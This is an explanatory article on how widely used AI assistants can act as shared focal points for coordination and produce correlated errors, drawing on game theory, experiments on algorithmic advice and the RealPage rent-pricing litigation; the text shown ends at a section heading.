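# AI assistants as shared focal points for belief, and the risk of correlated error

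## Common knowledge, focal points and independent errors

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini answer questions using a language model, a program that learns from very large amounts of text how to write plausible replies. A few companies supply most of the assistants in use, so people who have never met often ask the same model about the same thing and get similar replies. These replies can help them settle on the same course of action without conferring, but can also lead them all to make the same mistake. The ideas that explain both effects come from game theory, philosophy, psychology and statistics, and most of them predate AI assistants.

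OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published on September 29, reports 1.2 billion weekly users. Google announced in August, in *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026), that the app had passed one billion monthly users. Alphabet repeated the figure with its October results, and Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, compared it with 650 million a year earlier. The two companies count over different periods and many people use both products, so the figures cannot be added to get a total number of users. They also don't show how many people ask the same question. Whether people who separately read these assistants' answers can coordinate depends on what each reader knows about the others. Any gain in the crowd's accuracy depends on how correlated the readers' errors are.

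### Private, mutual and common knowledge

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) describes a class waiting for its instructor, Peter. A small extension of this example shows how the main terms differ. If Peter has told only one student that he will be late, she has private knowledge, and his message is a private signal, meaning evidence that only one person has. If he has told every student separately, his lateness is mutual knowledge, because each student knows it, though each may think she is the only one. If somebody then says aloud, "Peter told me he will be late again," the students learn nothing new about his lateness, but it becomes common knowledge. Each student now knows that the others know, knows that they know she knows, and so on without end. The remark is a public signal, meaning evidence that everyone receives and knows the others receive.

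Telling people what they already know can change what they do. A puzzle that the mathematician J. E. Littlewood published in 1953 shows why. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, some diners at a picnic have barbecue sauce on their faces, and each can see every face except her own. The cook announces that at least one face is messy and that he will ring a bell repeatedly until the messy diners have wiped themselves. If only one diner is messy, she sees only clean faces and wipes her own at the first ring. If two are messy, each sees one messy face and waits for that diner to react. When nobody wipes at the first ring, each realizes that her own face must be messy too, and both wipe at the second. By the same reasoning, k messy diners all wipe at ring k. When two or more faces are messy, every diner can see one before the announcement. But without the announcement the reasoning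 cannot start, because when two faces are messy, neither messy diner can be sure that the other sees a messy face.

### Focal points and conventions

Common knowledge matters most in a coordination game, where each person does best by choosing what the others choose. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) the economist Thomas Schelling reported asking a group of students when and where they would meet a stranger in New York City if the two could not communicate beforehand. Their most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. A library or a bar would have worked equally well if both people went there, but each could expect the other to think of the station because it was known as a meeting place. An option that people pick without communicating, because each expects the others to find it obvious, is called a focal point. Schelling also asked people to write down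 a claim on $100, which they would receive only if their claim and a partner's totaled $100 or less, and 36 of 40 claimed exactly $50. In 1994 Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden reproduced his informal findings under controlled conditions with money at stake.

The philosopher David Lewis explained in *Convention* (1969) how a solution can last after a focal point has solved a problem once. He defined a convention as a solution to a coordination game that people follow because it is common knowledge among them that they will, although another solution would have worked. Driving on the right is no better than driving on the left, but each driver keeps right because she expects the rest to, and because they all know that they all expect it. The chosen option need not be the best one, and a belief behind it need not be true. An assistant's mediocre suggestion for a meeting place would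 work as well as a good one if everybody expected everybody else to act on it.

In *The Electronic Mail Game*, Rubinstein (1989) imagined two players who must act together, only one of whom learns which of two coordination games they are in. They confirm this to each other by e-mail, and each message has a small chance of being lost. Rubinstein showed that even after a large but finite number of confirmations, each adding a layer of "she knows that he knows", the players are in a very different position from two people who have common knowledge of the game.

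People manage to arrange lunch by e-mail, so everyday coordination doesn't require strict common knowledge. Game theorists also use a graded notion, common p-belief, which Dov Monderer and Dov Samet set out in 1989. A claim is common p-belief in a group if everyone believes it with probability at least p, everyone believes with probability at least p that everyone does so, and so on. A group can act much as it would with common knowledge when p is close to 1, but often cannot when p is low.

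### How people judge what is public

No one can hold an endless list of nested beliefs in mind. In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) proposed that when people see that an event happened in the open, they take a shortcut and infer that any number of nested beliefs would be justified. They tested this in two experiments about what fictional characters know.

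The first experiment had 60 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, after excluding those who failed comprehension checks. Each participant read three short stories about two characters, Edward and Sally. In the public version of one story, the two are talking in their shared garden when a car crashes in front of them. In an asymmetrical version, Sally hears about the crash by telephone from her roommate, who adds that Edward saw it, but Edward doesn't know that she knows. In a reciprocal version, each learns that the other knows, but they never witness anything together. Participants then used a 100-point slider to rate how certain they were that Edward was thinking various thoughts. The simplest was that a crash had just happened, and the others contained two, four or six layers of knowledge about knowledge.

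After a public crash, participants' mean certainty was 88 percent for the crash itself, 76 percent for Sally's awareness of Edward's awareness of it (two layers), and 74 and 73 percent for four and six layers. Certainty hardly fell after the second layer, although the sentences became much harder to follow. The researchers also showed participants a sentence with 18 layers, which nobody can parse, and asked whether a belief of that kind would be justified however many layers it had. For the public event, 63 percent chose the commentator who said yes.

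Participants also inferred common knowledge where there was none. In the asymmetrical version, where Edward had no grounds for believing anything about Sally's knowledge, 23 percent still judged the 18-layer belief justified. The second experiment, which used animated videos and had 57 participants, included a clearer case. Two security guards in a library both see a student spill coffee, but they stand in different aisles and neither sees the other. De Freitas and colleagues call this private knowledge, though it fits the encyclopedia's definition of mutual knowledge. Certainty about the guards' nested beliefs should have been at the bottom of the scale, but it averaged between 30 and 36 percent. When the guards could not see each other, 17.5 percent of participants thought the 18-layer belief was justified, compared with 89.5 percent when the guards stood in plain view. Two of the three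 researchers made a version of this mistake themselves while designing the questions, and the third noticed it.

The samples were small, and participants judged pairs of characters in stories rather than deciding what to do in a crowd. Some of the excess certainty may also reflect a reluctance to use the ends of the slider. The contrast between public and non-public events is large enough to be credible despite these limitations. It also agrees with earlier experiments, reviewed in the paper, in which people imagined themselves as hunters who could catch large game only together. They chose the joint hunt more often after a smoke signal that both hunters could see than after a sequence of one-way messages.

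### When a chatbot's answer becomes common knowledge

De Freitas and colleagues give the example of an apartment building whose residents look through cracks in their drapes and see the same act of vandalism in the courtyard. They all know about it, but none can tell that the neighbours do. In a similar example from Geurts (2024), Betty can e-mail Fred and Barney separately to say she will be in town tomorrow, or she can send one message to both. Each man learns that the other has the news only if she sends the joint message. A reply that an assistant gives on one person's screen is like one of the separate e-mails. Even if a hundred million people read the same sentence this way, the result would be mutual knowledge at most. If the sentence is false, "mutual belief" is more accurate, though a credible falsehood works just like a fact for coordination.

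If one of Peter's students asks an assistant which chapter the exam covers and posts the reply in the class's group chat, where each member can see that the others are reading, the reply becomes common knowledge, like the remark in the classroom. Assistants now also post directly in group conversations. *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (赛博禅心, 2026), a Chinese-language rundown of OpenAI's September event, lists shared tasks for teams and the option of calling ChatGPT into conversations on Slack and Microsoft Teams. A reply in a busy channel can become common knowledge within the team. In a channel that members rarely open, it is closer to the view through the drapes. In either case, it reaches only the people who can see the channel.

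An answer could also spread without anyone posting it, if each person knew that the others ask the same assistant and get the same reply. Some of this knowledge is already public, since news outlets print the usage figures and most people have heard of ChatGPT and assume that others have too. Advertising can have this effect. As De Freitas and colleagues point out, a prominent advertisement for a new technical standard reassures each viewer that other viewers know of it too. So two strangers who had to make the same choice without communicating could each reason that the other would ask ChatGPT, much as Schelling's students reasoned about Grand Central. But only the assistant is publicly known, so the strangers' plan works only if it gives them both the same reply, and several things can prevent that.

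Two people who consult an AI assistant may not use the same product. Rijo cites estimates by the measurement firm Comscore of the prompts that Americans send to seven assistants. ChatGPT's share fell from 70 percent in January 2026 to 50 percent in June, while Gemini's rose from 17 to 30 percent. The chance that two prompts drawn at random from that pool went to the same assistant, which is the sum of the squared shares, was a little over one half in January and a little over one third in June. These figures are rough because Comscore did not disclose its panel sizes or margins of error. Even two people with the same app may use different models. According to Rijo, free Gemini accounts have had access only to the smallest model, Flash-Lite, since October 9, while paying users can choose stronger ones.

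Personalization is another obstacle. Assistants can draw on a user's earlier conversations, stated preferences and location, so two people who ask for a good restaurant may get different suggestions, and neither knows what information the assistant has about the other. Wording also matters, because a person who asks whether a medicine is safe has asked a different question from one who asks about its dangers, even if both would later describe their questions the same way.

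The same question in the same words can also produce different replies by chance, because a language model assigns probabilities to the possible next fragments of its reply and the software usually draws one of them at random. Suppose an assistant gives reply A in nine sessions out of ten, independently each time. Someone who has received A and knows this rate can be 90 percent sure that one particular other person received it too, 81 percent sure that two others did, and 35 percent sure that ten others did. So in a game where everyone must match, the p in common p-belief falls quickly as the group grows. This random variation matters less in a game where it is enough for most people to match.

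How much this weakens the assistant as a focal point depends on the question. Every product tells every user that Paris is the capital of France, however the question is worded, but people could already coordinate on that answer without an assistant. The obstacles are most serious for open choices with many acceptable options, where people who cannot confer would most want a focal point. The errors people made in experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, which did not involve chatbots, suggest a further risk. Some people who read a reply in private may assume that everybody now knows what it says, and act in the expectation of support from others that does not exist.

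### Why independent errors cancel

In a coordination game, people gain from making the same choice, but when a group is trying to find out what is true, differences between its members are useful. If one person overestimates the height of a tower by ten metres and another underestimates it by ten, their average is right. Errors cancel more reliably as the group grows, provided that knowing one person's error doesn't help predict another's.

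To make this precise, suppose n people estimate the same quantity. Each person's error is zero on average and has variance σ² (the average squared error), and the errors of any two people have correlation r. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 that they are identical. The variance of the sum of the errors consists of n individual terms of σ² and n(n − 1) cross terms of rσ², one for each ordered pair of people. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

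Variance of the average = (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

If r is 0, this is σ²/n, and the error of the average shrinks steadily as people join. If r is above 0, one can ask how many fully independent people would produce an average with the same variance. Call that number m, set σ²/m equal to the expression above and solve:

Effective number of independent judgments = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 100 people with r = 0, the effective number is 100. With r = 0.2, it is 100/20.8, or about 4.8. If each person's guess about the tower is typically off by ten metres, the average of 100 independent guesses is typically off by one metre. With a correlation of 0.2, the average is typically off by about 4.6 metres.

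| Error correlation r | Effective number, 100 people | Effective number, 10,000 people | Upper limit for any crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10,000 | none |
| 0.01 | 50.3 | 99.0 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 16.8 | 20.0 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last column is 1/r. This limit exists because averaging removes the part of each person's error that is peculiar to them but leaves the part everyone shares unchanged. With r = 0.2, going from 100 people to 10,000 adds almost nothing.

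A shared source can produce a correlation of 0.2 without influencing the whole group. Suppose 45 of the 100 people copy one assistant's estimate, the other 55 think for themselves, and the assistant is as accurate as a typical person. The correlation averaged over all pairs is then exactly 0.2, and the plain average of all 100 estimates is only as accurate as the average of 4.8 independent judgments. The 55 people who did not copy would have provided 55 independent judgments by themselves. Much of the loss comes from not knowing which estimates are copies, since anyone who knew could count the 45 as a single estimate and recover the equivalent of 56 independent judgments.

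Assistants may be more accurate than the people who consult them, and someone who only wants a good answer for herself loses nothing if a million others receive the same one. But a group that pools its members' judgments can lose accuracy when their errors are correlated. In a group of 100, raising the correlation between members' errors from r = 0 to r = 0.2 multiplies the variance of the average by 20.8. To offset this, each member's typical error would have to shrink to about 22 percent of its former size. An assistant that raised the correlation this much while halving everyone's typical error would therefore make the group's average less accurate, even though each member became more accurate.

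Votes on yes-or-no questions behave in a similar way, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century. If 101 people are each right 60 percent of the time, independently, their majority is right about 98 percent of the time. If all 101 instead repeat the answer of one assistant that is right 60 percent of the time, the vote is always unanimous, but the majority is right no more often than the assistant is.

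These formulas are simplifications that assume everyone is equally accurate. The effective-number formula also uses a single correlation for every pair, whereas real groups contain clusters. Spreading users across several companies does not bring r down to zero if the companies' models tend to make the same mistakes.

### Herding by imitation and through a shared source

Herding means many people acting alike, and it can happen whether or not they watch one another. In herding by imitation, people see what others do and follow. A tourist picks the busy restaurant over the empty one next door, which makes it busier. In the extreme form, an information cascade, people rationally follow the public evidence and stop revealing their own. Herding through a shared source doesn't require people to observe one another. De Freitas and colleagues mention corals, which release their eggs and sperm together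 by using the full moon as a cue and don't have to copy one another. Investors who each ask the same assistant whether to sell a share could all sell on the same morning, each believing she had decided independently.

Hiding other people's choices stops imitation but has no effect on a herd that formed through a shared source. Cutting off the source, for instance when an assistant goes down for a few hours, stops herding through that source but not imitation. The timing differs too, since imitation spreads from early movers to late ones and people with a common source can move all at once. A shared source is also harder to notice from inside. The tourist can see the queue and may suspect that the people in it are only following one another. Someone who hears the same opinion from five acquaintances, each of whom asked an assistant in private, sees no such sign and is likely to count five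 confirmations, when the effective number may be close to one.

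## Acting on advice that others also receive

A person who knows that others have received the same advice can have reason to follow it both because it may be right and because the others may act on it. An investor who plans to sell a share soon, for example, cares about what the company will earn and what other investors will think the share is worth. *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) models people in this position mathematically and shows that giving them shared information can make them less accurate, even if they all reason correctly.

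### Being right and matching others

In the model, many people each choose a number. Each wants her number to be close to some true value, such as the worth of a share, and also close to the numbers the others choose. She puts weight r (between 0 and 1, not a correlation) on matching others and weight 1 − r on being right. Her penalties grow with the square of each distance. Whatever one person gains by guessing the crowd better than average, others lose, so the group's welfare is minus the average squared distance between its members' numbers and the truth.

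Everyone sees a public signal, which is common knowledge, and each person also has a private signal. The public signal has precision a and each private signal has precision b, where precision is 1 divided by the variance of a signal's error. Someone who only wanted to be right would weight the two signals in proportion to their precision, giving the public one a weight of a/(a + b).

Someone who also wants to match others must guess what they will choose. She knows which public signal they have seen but not their private signals, so she relies more on the public signal when guessing their choices than when estimating the truth. Suppose a is 1 and b is 8. Her private signal gets a weight of 89 percent in her estimate of the truth, but only 79 percent in her estimate of what the others believe on average, because she expects the public signal to have influenced them too. It gets 70 percent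 in her estimate of what they think the others believe. Each further layer of beliefs about beliefs moves her estimate closer to the public signal.

Her best choice is (1 − r) times her estimate of the truth plus r times her estimate of the others' average choice. To find the equilibrium, suppose everyone else puts a weight of k on their private signal and 1 − k on the public one. Private errors cancel out in a large group, so she expects the average choice to be k times the truth plus (1 − k) times the public signal. Her own best weight on her private signal is then (1 − r + rk) × b/(a + b). In equilibrium she weights the signals as everyone else does, so this must equal k. Solving for k gives:

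Weight on the private signal = b(1 − r) / (a + b(1 − r))

Weight on the public signal = a / (a + b(1 − r))

People therefore act as if their private signals had a precision of b(1 − r) instead of b. The expected squared error of a person's choice is the sum of each squared weight divided by that signal's precision, which gives:

Expected welfare = −(a + b(1 − r)²) / (a + b(1 − r))²

The table shows the results for r = 0.75 and b = 8. The last two columns show the weight that would make people most accurate and the welfare that would result from using it.

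| Public precision a | Weight people put on the public signal | Expected welfare | Most accurate weight | Welfare with that weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no public signal) | 0 | −0.125 | 0 | −0.125 |
| 1 | 0.33 | −0.167 | 0.11 | −0.111 |
| 4 | 0.67 | −0.125 | 0.33 | −0.083 |
| 8 | 0.80 | −0.085 | 0.50 | −0.063 |
| 32 | 0.94 | −0.028 | 0.80 | −0.025 |

A public signal with a precision of 1 gives everyone more evidence but raises their average squared error by a third, because they put three times as much weight on it as accuracy alone would justify. Nobody can do better by changing course alone, since a person who relied more on her private signal would be closer to the truth but further from the crowd. When the public signal's precision reaches 4, the average squared error is the same as it was without the signal, and at higher precisions it is lower.

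Morris and Shin were thinking mainly of central banks and statistical offices. They mention that Australia moved from monthly to quarterly balance-of-trade figures because officials felt that errors in the monthly figures were making financial markets too volatile. They also point out that people have less reason to gather private evidence if they will give it little weight. When gathering it takes effort or money, some of it may never reach the group.

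### How imprecise the shared signal must be

In a comment with the same main title, *Social Value of Public Information*, Svensson (2006) argued that the harm arises only in unusual conditions. A small increase in the public signal's precision lowers welfare only if a/b, the ratio of its precision to that of a person's private information, is less than (2r − 1)(1 − r). This expression is positive only when r is above one half, so people must care more about matching than about being right. Its maximum is one eighth, at r = 0.75. A slightly better public signal can therefore do harm only if the signal is less than one eighth as precise as a person's private information. Svensson considered this very unlikely for a central bank, which spends far more on collecting and analysing data than any individual does.

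The one-eighth threshold applies to small improvements in an existing public signal. The threshold for the signal to be better than no signal is higher. Svensson showed that the group is worse off with the signal than without it if a is less than b(2r − 1), which is 4 in the example. At a precision of 2, improving the signal further no longer hurts the group, but the group would still do better without it. Since 2r − 1 is always below 1, a public signal at least as precise as the private ones is always better than no signal.

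Morris, Shin and Tong accepted Svensson's conclusions in their reply to him, *Social Value of Public Information*. They added that when people care almost entirely about matching each other's actions, a public signal must be nearly as precise as a private one to be worth having. If r, the weight people place on matching, is 0.95, for instance, the public signal must be at least 90 percent as precise.

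In the model, users are better off with a public reply from an AI assistant if the assistant is at least as well informed as a typical user, however much users care about matching one another. Assistants probably meet this condition on most questions of general knowledge. They are less likely to meet it where users have first-hand evidence, for example about how customers in their own shop have been behaving. Whether an assistant helps or harms a group could therefore depend on the question.

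### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that people know how precise each signal is. Suppose that r is 0.75 and b is 8, as before, and that the assistant's true precision is 1, but its confident tone leads everyone to believe it is 8. They then put a weight of 0.8 on its reply, and their expected welfare falls to −0.645, much worse than anything in the table. Their average squared error is about five times what it would have been without the assistant.

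The model also assumes that the shared signal is common knowledge, but most people read an assistant's replies in private. Users who don't realize that others have received the same reply expect those others to be right on average. Their best guess of what others will do is then the same as their best guess of the truth, so they have no reason to give the reply extra weight. With a public precision of 1, they would reach −0.111, as in the table's last column, instead of −0.167. They would still share the assistant's error, but they would not exaggerate it by trying to match one another.

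Welfare in the model depends on each member's accuracy, whereas the outcome of a market or a vote depends on the members' combined choices. Morris and Shin considered a variation in which a central bank cares about the average choice. When both signals have a precision of 8, the public signal makes each member more accurate. But its error remains in the group's average, which has an expected squared error of 0.08. If a large group relied only on private signals, the error of its average would be close to zero.

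That comparison assumes that private errors are independent, which they won't be if people have absorbed the same mistaken conventional wisdom. Morris and colleagues give an example with two people whose private signals share part of their error. A central bank has one source that contains the shared error and another that is free of it, and it can publish either its best estimate from both sources or the clean source alone. If r is 0.5 and the shared error is twice as large in the bank's source as in the private signals, the best estimate can have half the error variance of the clean source and still leave people less accurate, with an expected squared error of 0.389 compared with 0.347. Svensson replied that it is more natural to assume the shared error is equally large in both, and in that case publishing the best estimate cuts the expected squared error to 0.2. Language models learn from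 many of the same texts that their users read, so an assistant's errors probably overlap somewhat with its users' errors, but it is hard to know in advance how much they overlap on a given question.

Morris and Shin treat matching as a contest in which one person's gain is another's loss. In a coordination game, everyone gains from matching, so the extra weight on the public signal is useful. *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2007) analysed a wider class of situations and found that a motive to match makes people's choices more sensitive to public information and the total more volatile. Whether this is good or bad for the group depends on how much the group benefits from matching.

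### Similar information and bank runs

Depositors who hear bad news about their bank also have a motive to do what other depositors do, since a bank that could survive a few withdrawals may fail if everyone withdraws at once. Researchers and news outlets have linked the 2023 run on Silicon Valley Bank to depositors reading the same information on Twitter. *Similarity of Information in Games* (Basak, Deb and Kuvalekar, 2026) shows that whether a run can be larger when people's information is more alike depends on what "alike" means.

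In the paper's example, two depositors each decide whether to stay with a bank or run. The bank's health is 3/2 (sound), 1/2 (middling) or −1/2 (failing), and each depositor receives a fairly accurate private signal of it. Running pays 0. Staying pays the bank's health if the other depositor stays, and 1 less if the other runs. A depositor with a good signal stays whatever the other does, and one with a bad signal runs. If the signal is middling, staying is worth about 1/2 minus the probability that the other runs, so she runs if she thinks the other will probably run too. In the largest possible run, depositors run on middling signals as well as bad ones. This can happen only if a depositor with a middling signal is confident enough that the other's signal is not good.

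Now suppose that the two depositors less often receive opposite signals, one good and one bad, and more often receive signals one step apart. The correlation between their signals rises because extreme disagreements are rarer. But if each signal is to remain as common as before, it must also become rarer for both depositors to receive a middling signal. A depositor with a middling signal now thinks it more likely that the other has a good one, and she may decide to stay. The largest run may then be impossible, even though the depositors' information is more correlated.

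Basak and colleagues propose a different measure of similarity. They call information more similar when each person, whatever signal she received, thinks it more likely that any other person received exactly the same one. In the coordination games they study, this kind of similarity does make larger runs possible. It also makes smaller runs possible, because a reassuring signal can keep everyone from running if each person believes the others have seen it. The theory doesn't determine which will happen.

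An AI assistant's replies may be highly correlated and still leave each user unsure what the others have read, if the assistant words its warnings differently for different users and some sound much milder than others. Sending everyone the same sentence would leave less doubt, provided that people knew it was the same. In congestion games, where people do best by avoiding what others choose, greater similarity makes it harder, rather than easier, for everyone to follow the same strategy. Drivers looking for an empty road, for example, each expect to meet the others on the recommended one.

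### An experiment with individual and shared advice

Firms that sell the same product also have reason to avoid doing what their rivals do, because a firm earns less from extra output when the others are already producing a lot. *Individualized Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets* (Rebholz, Uphoff and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on how people in this position use advice from an algorithm. The 129 participants, recruited online in the United Kingdom, played 25 periods of a Cournot game in groups of three. In each period, every participant acted as a firm and chose how much to produce, from 0 to 100 units. The price was 100 minus the group's total output, or zero if the total exceeded 100, and each unit cost 1 to make.

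The game has a single Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no firm can gain by changing its own output alone. At this equilibrium, each firm produces 24.75 units and earns about 613 points per period. If all three cut their output to 16.50 units, the collusive quantity, the price almost doubles and each earns about 817. Collusion is hard to sustain because a firm that raises its output to 33 while the others stay at 16.50 earns 1,089.

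Each group was assigned to one of four conditions. In the first, participants received no advice. In the second, each participant received an individual recommendation, the most profitable response to her two rivals' output in the previous period plus a little random variation. In the shared condition, all three participants received the average of their individual recommendations. In the biased condition, the recommendations were individual but 8.25 units too low, the difference between the Nash quantity and the collusive one. Participants knew whether their advice was individual or shared, but not that some of it was biased. The instructions compared the algorithm's variability to that of ChatGPT, though the algorithm was a simple formula, not a language model.

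By the last period, members of groups with biased advice were producing an estimated 6.1 units less than participants without advice, 5.9 less than those with shared advice and 3.4 less than those with unbiased individual advice. Their profits were clearly higher than those of the groups with no advice or shared advice, but the difference from the groups with unbiased individual advice, about 109 points per period, was not statistically significant. Their final output, estimated by regression, was roughly 21.5 units per person, still above the collusive quantity.

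This happened even though members of a group with biased advice received different recommendations, all too low by the same amount. For someone worried about AI assistants, this may be the most important result, because personalized replies can differ from user to user and still share a bias. The groups could not communicate, and the instructions did not suggest holding back output.

Participants followed unbiased individual advice more closely than shared advice. Over the 25 periods, the gap between their output and the algorithm's recommendation shrank when the advice was individual and unbiased, but not detectably when it was shared or biased. Differences between conditions and periods accounted for only about 1 percent of the variation in this gap. The speed at which output approached the Nash quantity did not differ significantly between individual and shared advice.

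Rebholz and colleagues offer several explanations but tested none of them. The individual advice was better, because each recommendation fitted one participant's situation, whereas the shared number was an average over three. The word "individual" may also have suggested quality, or participants may have valued advice more because it felt like their own. Participants' ratings give the last two explanations little support. Trust in the algorithm was about the same in all three advice conditions, and participants with individual advice were not significantly more likely to say that it responded to their own behaviour.

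Morris and Shin's theory suggests a further reason. They showed that when people gain by differing from others, as in the Cournot game, the bias in their main model reverses, and people put too much weight on private signals and too little on public ones. A participant who knows that her rivals have received the same number has some reason to move away from it. If this helps explain the result, the result may not carry over to cases where people gain by matching others, in which shared advice should have the advantage.

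The experiment had no condition in which all three participants received the same biased advice. The researchers left it out for lack of money, although it comes closest to the case that worries competition authorities, in which one company sends the same recommendation to every firm in a market. They thought it highly plausible that such advice would have a similar effect, and cited an earlier experiment on prices.

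### When every seller receives the same price

The results of that earlier experiment are less simple. Hunold and Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic price recommendations and collusion*, had 162 people play sellers in a laboratory in Düsseldorf. In each round, three sellers of an identical product each chose a whole-number price from 1 to 10. The lowest-priced seller got all 30 customers, and tied sellers split them equally. After each round, the game had a 95 percent chance of continuing. A third of the participants received no recommendation. The others received a recommended price before every round, and knew that their two rivals saw the same one and that the algorithm was meant to raise the sellers' joint profits over the long run.

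Hunold and Werner used two algorithms. The strict one recommended a price of 10 until a seller charged less, then 1 for three rounds as a punishment, and then 10 again. No seller could gain by departing from it if the other two always followed it. The soft algorithm also began at 10, but when the sellers' prices differed, it recommended the lowest price from the previous round. Once all three charged the same price, it went back to 10.

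When the recommended price rose by 1, participants raised their own by between 0.20 and 0.57, depending on the algorithm and the statistical model. But they tended to undercut the recommendation when it was high and to exceed it when it called for punishment. Average market prices under the strict algorithm were statistically indistinguishable from prices without recommendations, and under the soft algorithm they were lower. When a seller undercut the soft algorithm's recommendation, the next recommendation fell, somebody undercut that too, and prices kept falling.

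The strict algorithm did make markets differ more from one another. The table shows average market prices across the six groups of nine participants in each condition. The researchers reshuffled people within each group between games.

| Condition | Lowest group | Median | Highest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | 2.62 | 4.42 | 4.94 |
| Strict algorithm | 1.45 | 4.71 | 7.96 |
| Soft algorithm | 1.71 | 2.77 | 3.50 |

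With the strict algorithm, one group came fairly close to the monopoly price of 10, while another came close to full competition. The algorithm lowered prices in markets whose sellers said they were less willing to punish unfair behaviour. Six groups per condition are too few to say how often a shared recommendation would lead to collusion. But the experiment shows that a recommendation can fail to produce collusion even when everyone knows it is shared and meant to benefit them all.

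*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result with an algorithm that had learned to collude. In one condition, participants could hand their pricing over to the algorithm at the start of each game, and in the other they received recommendations they could override. Average prices were lower in both conditions than when participants set prices by themselves.

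Collusion was unusually difficult in Hunold and Werner's game because a seller who undercut the others by the smallest possible amount took every customer. The firms in Rebholz and colleagues' study could not win the whole market by undercutting, which may be one reason biased advice moved them further. Undercutting usually brings a smaller reward in real markets, since products differ and customers don't all switch at once.

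### RealPage and apartment rents

The best-known real case of a common recommendation involves RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. According to Rebholz and colleagues, many large landlords in the United States used the software, which based its recommendations on data pooled from competing landlords. Antitrust specialists call this alleged arrangement hub-and-spoke collusion. The landlords (the spokes) don't need to talk to one another because each deals with the same company (the hub). Each can also expect the others to follow similar recommendations, which makes it less risky to charge higher rents.

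Renters began filing class actions in late 2022. According to *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026), the suits named RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators, and alleged that RealPage's software had let landlords collude to raise rents. A federal court in Nashville has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, according to a filing of October 15, 2026. The settlements permanently end the renters' claims against the participating companies.

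Government cases have proceeded alongside the class actions. The US Department of Justice sued RealPage in August 2024 and has since settled with the company. RealPage argues that this settlement leaves nothing for the states also suing it to pursue. *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*, from the legal news service Law360, reports that the states have asked a federal court in North Carolina to reject that argument. Some landlords have settled in the same case. LivCor, a subsidiary of the investment firm Blackstone, agreed to pay nine states $7 million in penalties, according to Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*. The District of Columbia has its own suit against RealPage and several landlords. The jury trial was set for March 29, 2027, but the judge has cancelled that date, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust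 Trial Delayed*.

Settlements don't establish whether the software raised rents, or by how much. But the litigation shows that companies can face large claims over a shared recommendation even if no landlord has to accept it. According to Hunold and Werner, hotels in New Jersey that used a common pricing tool argued that its recommendations were not binding, and US authorities answered that non-binding recommendations can still help competitors collude.

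Collusion is harder when landlords ask a general-purpose AI assistant what rent to charge than when they use RealPage. The assistant does not normally have their rivals' confidential data, and a landlord can't be sure that her rivals use the assistant or get a similar figure from it. The biased-advice condition in Rebholz and colleagues' experiment is still a reason for caution, since a common tendency to suggest high rents could raise rents even if no landlord relies on the others to follow the advice.

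### Knowing that others may use AI

An assistant can also change the behaviour of people who receive no advice from it. *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI* (Atella-Suri and Kube, 2026) reports an online experiment at the University of Bonn that compared two sets of participants who were not allowed to use AI. The 81 people in one set knew that nobody else in their group was allowed to use it either. The 80 in the other knew that some members of their group were allowed to use AI and might be making their decisions with its help.

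All of them played two games in groups of four. In the public goods game, each person had 20 tokens and could keep them or contribute them to a common pool. Every contributed token paid each member 0.4 coins, so contributing benefited the group but cost the contributor more than she got back. In the weakest-link game, each person had 20 hours to divide between a private project, which paid one coin per hour, and a joint one. The joint project paid each member 1.6 coins for every hour given by the member who gave least. If all four gave 20 hours, each earned 32 coins, and if all gave none, each earned 20. Someone who gave 20 hours while another member gave none earned nothing.

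Atella-Suri and Kube expected the possibility of AI use to reduce contributions to the common pool, because people would expect AI to recommend selfish choices. They also expected it to increase effort in the weakest-link game, where an adviser that reasons well should recommend working hard because everyone gains from it. Contributions did fall, from 9.53 to 7.39 tokens (about 22 percent), but effort also fell, from 12.62 to 10.4 hours (about 18 percent). The paper gives 29 and 21 percent because it divides the differences by the lower figures. The statistical evidence is moderate (p = 0.042 for contributions and p = 0.031 for effort).

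Participants' readiness to match one another changed much less. Atella-Suri and Kube also asked them what they would do for each possible level of contribution or effort by the others. In both sets, between 73 and 86 percent would give more if the others did, with no significant difference between the sets in either game. In the weakest-link game, the effort they expected from others fell from 11.38 to 9.41 hours. They also felt less close to group members who might use AI, rating their closeness at 5 instead of 6.2 on an 11-point scale. It is therefore plausible that they held back because they expected less of the others, but the experiment cannot prove this because it did not vary those expectations separately. Some may also have resented a ban that did not apply to everyone.

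Participants had good reason to be unsure what AI would advise. Atella-Suri and Kube described the games to two models 100 times each and asked for a recommendation. In the weakest-link game, ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended 0 hours in 81 runs and the full 20 hours in 11, while Gemini 3 Fast recommended 20 hours in 95. If all four members of a group asked Gemini, and its replies varied independently, there would be about an 81 percent chance that all four would be told to give 20 hours. If one of the four asked ChatGPT instead, the chance would be about 9 percent.

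## How well language models converge on the same choice

ChatGPT and Gemini gave nearly opposite advice in the weakest-link game, but that was one question put to two models. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 models with 301 people on 12 everyday questions, such as naming a city or a colour. Algorithmic monoculture is when many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar algorithms. The experiment measured how similar the models' answers were, and how much this changed when matching or differing was rewarded.

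### Picking, matching and differing

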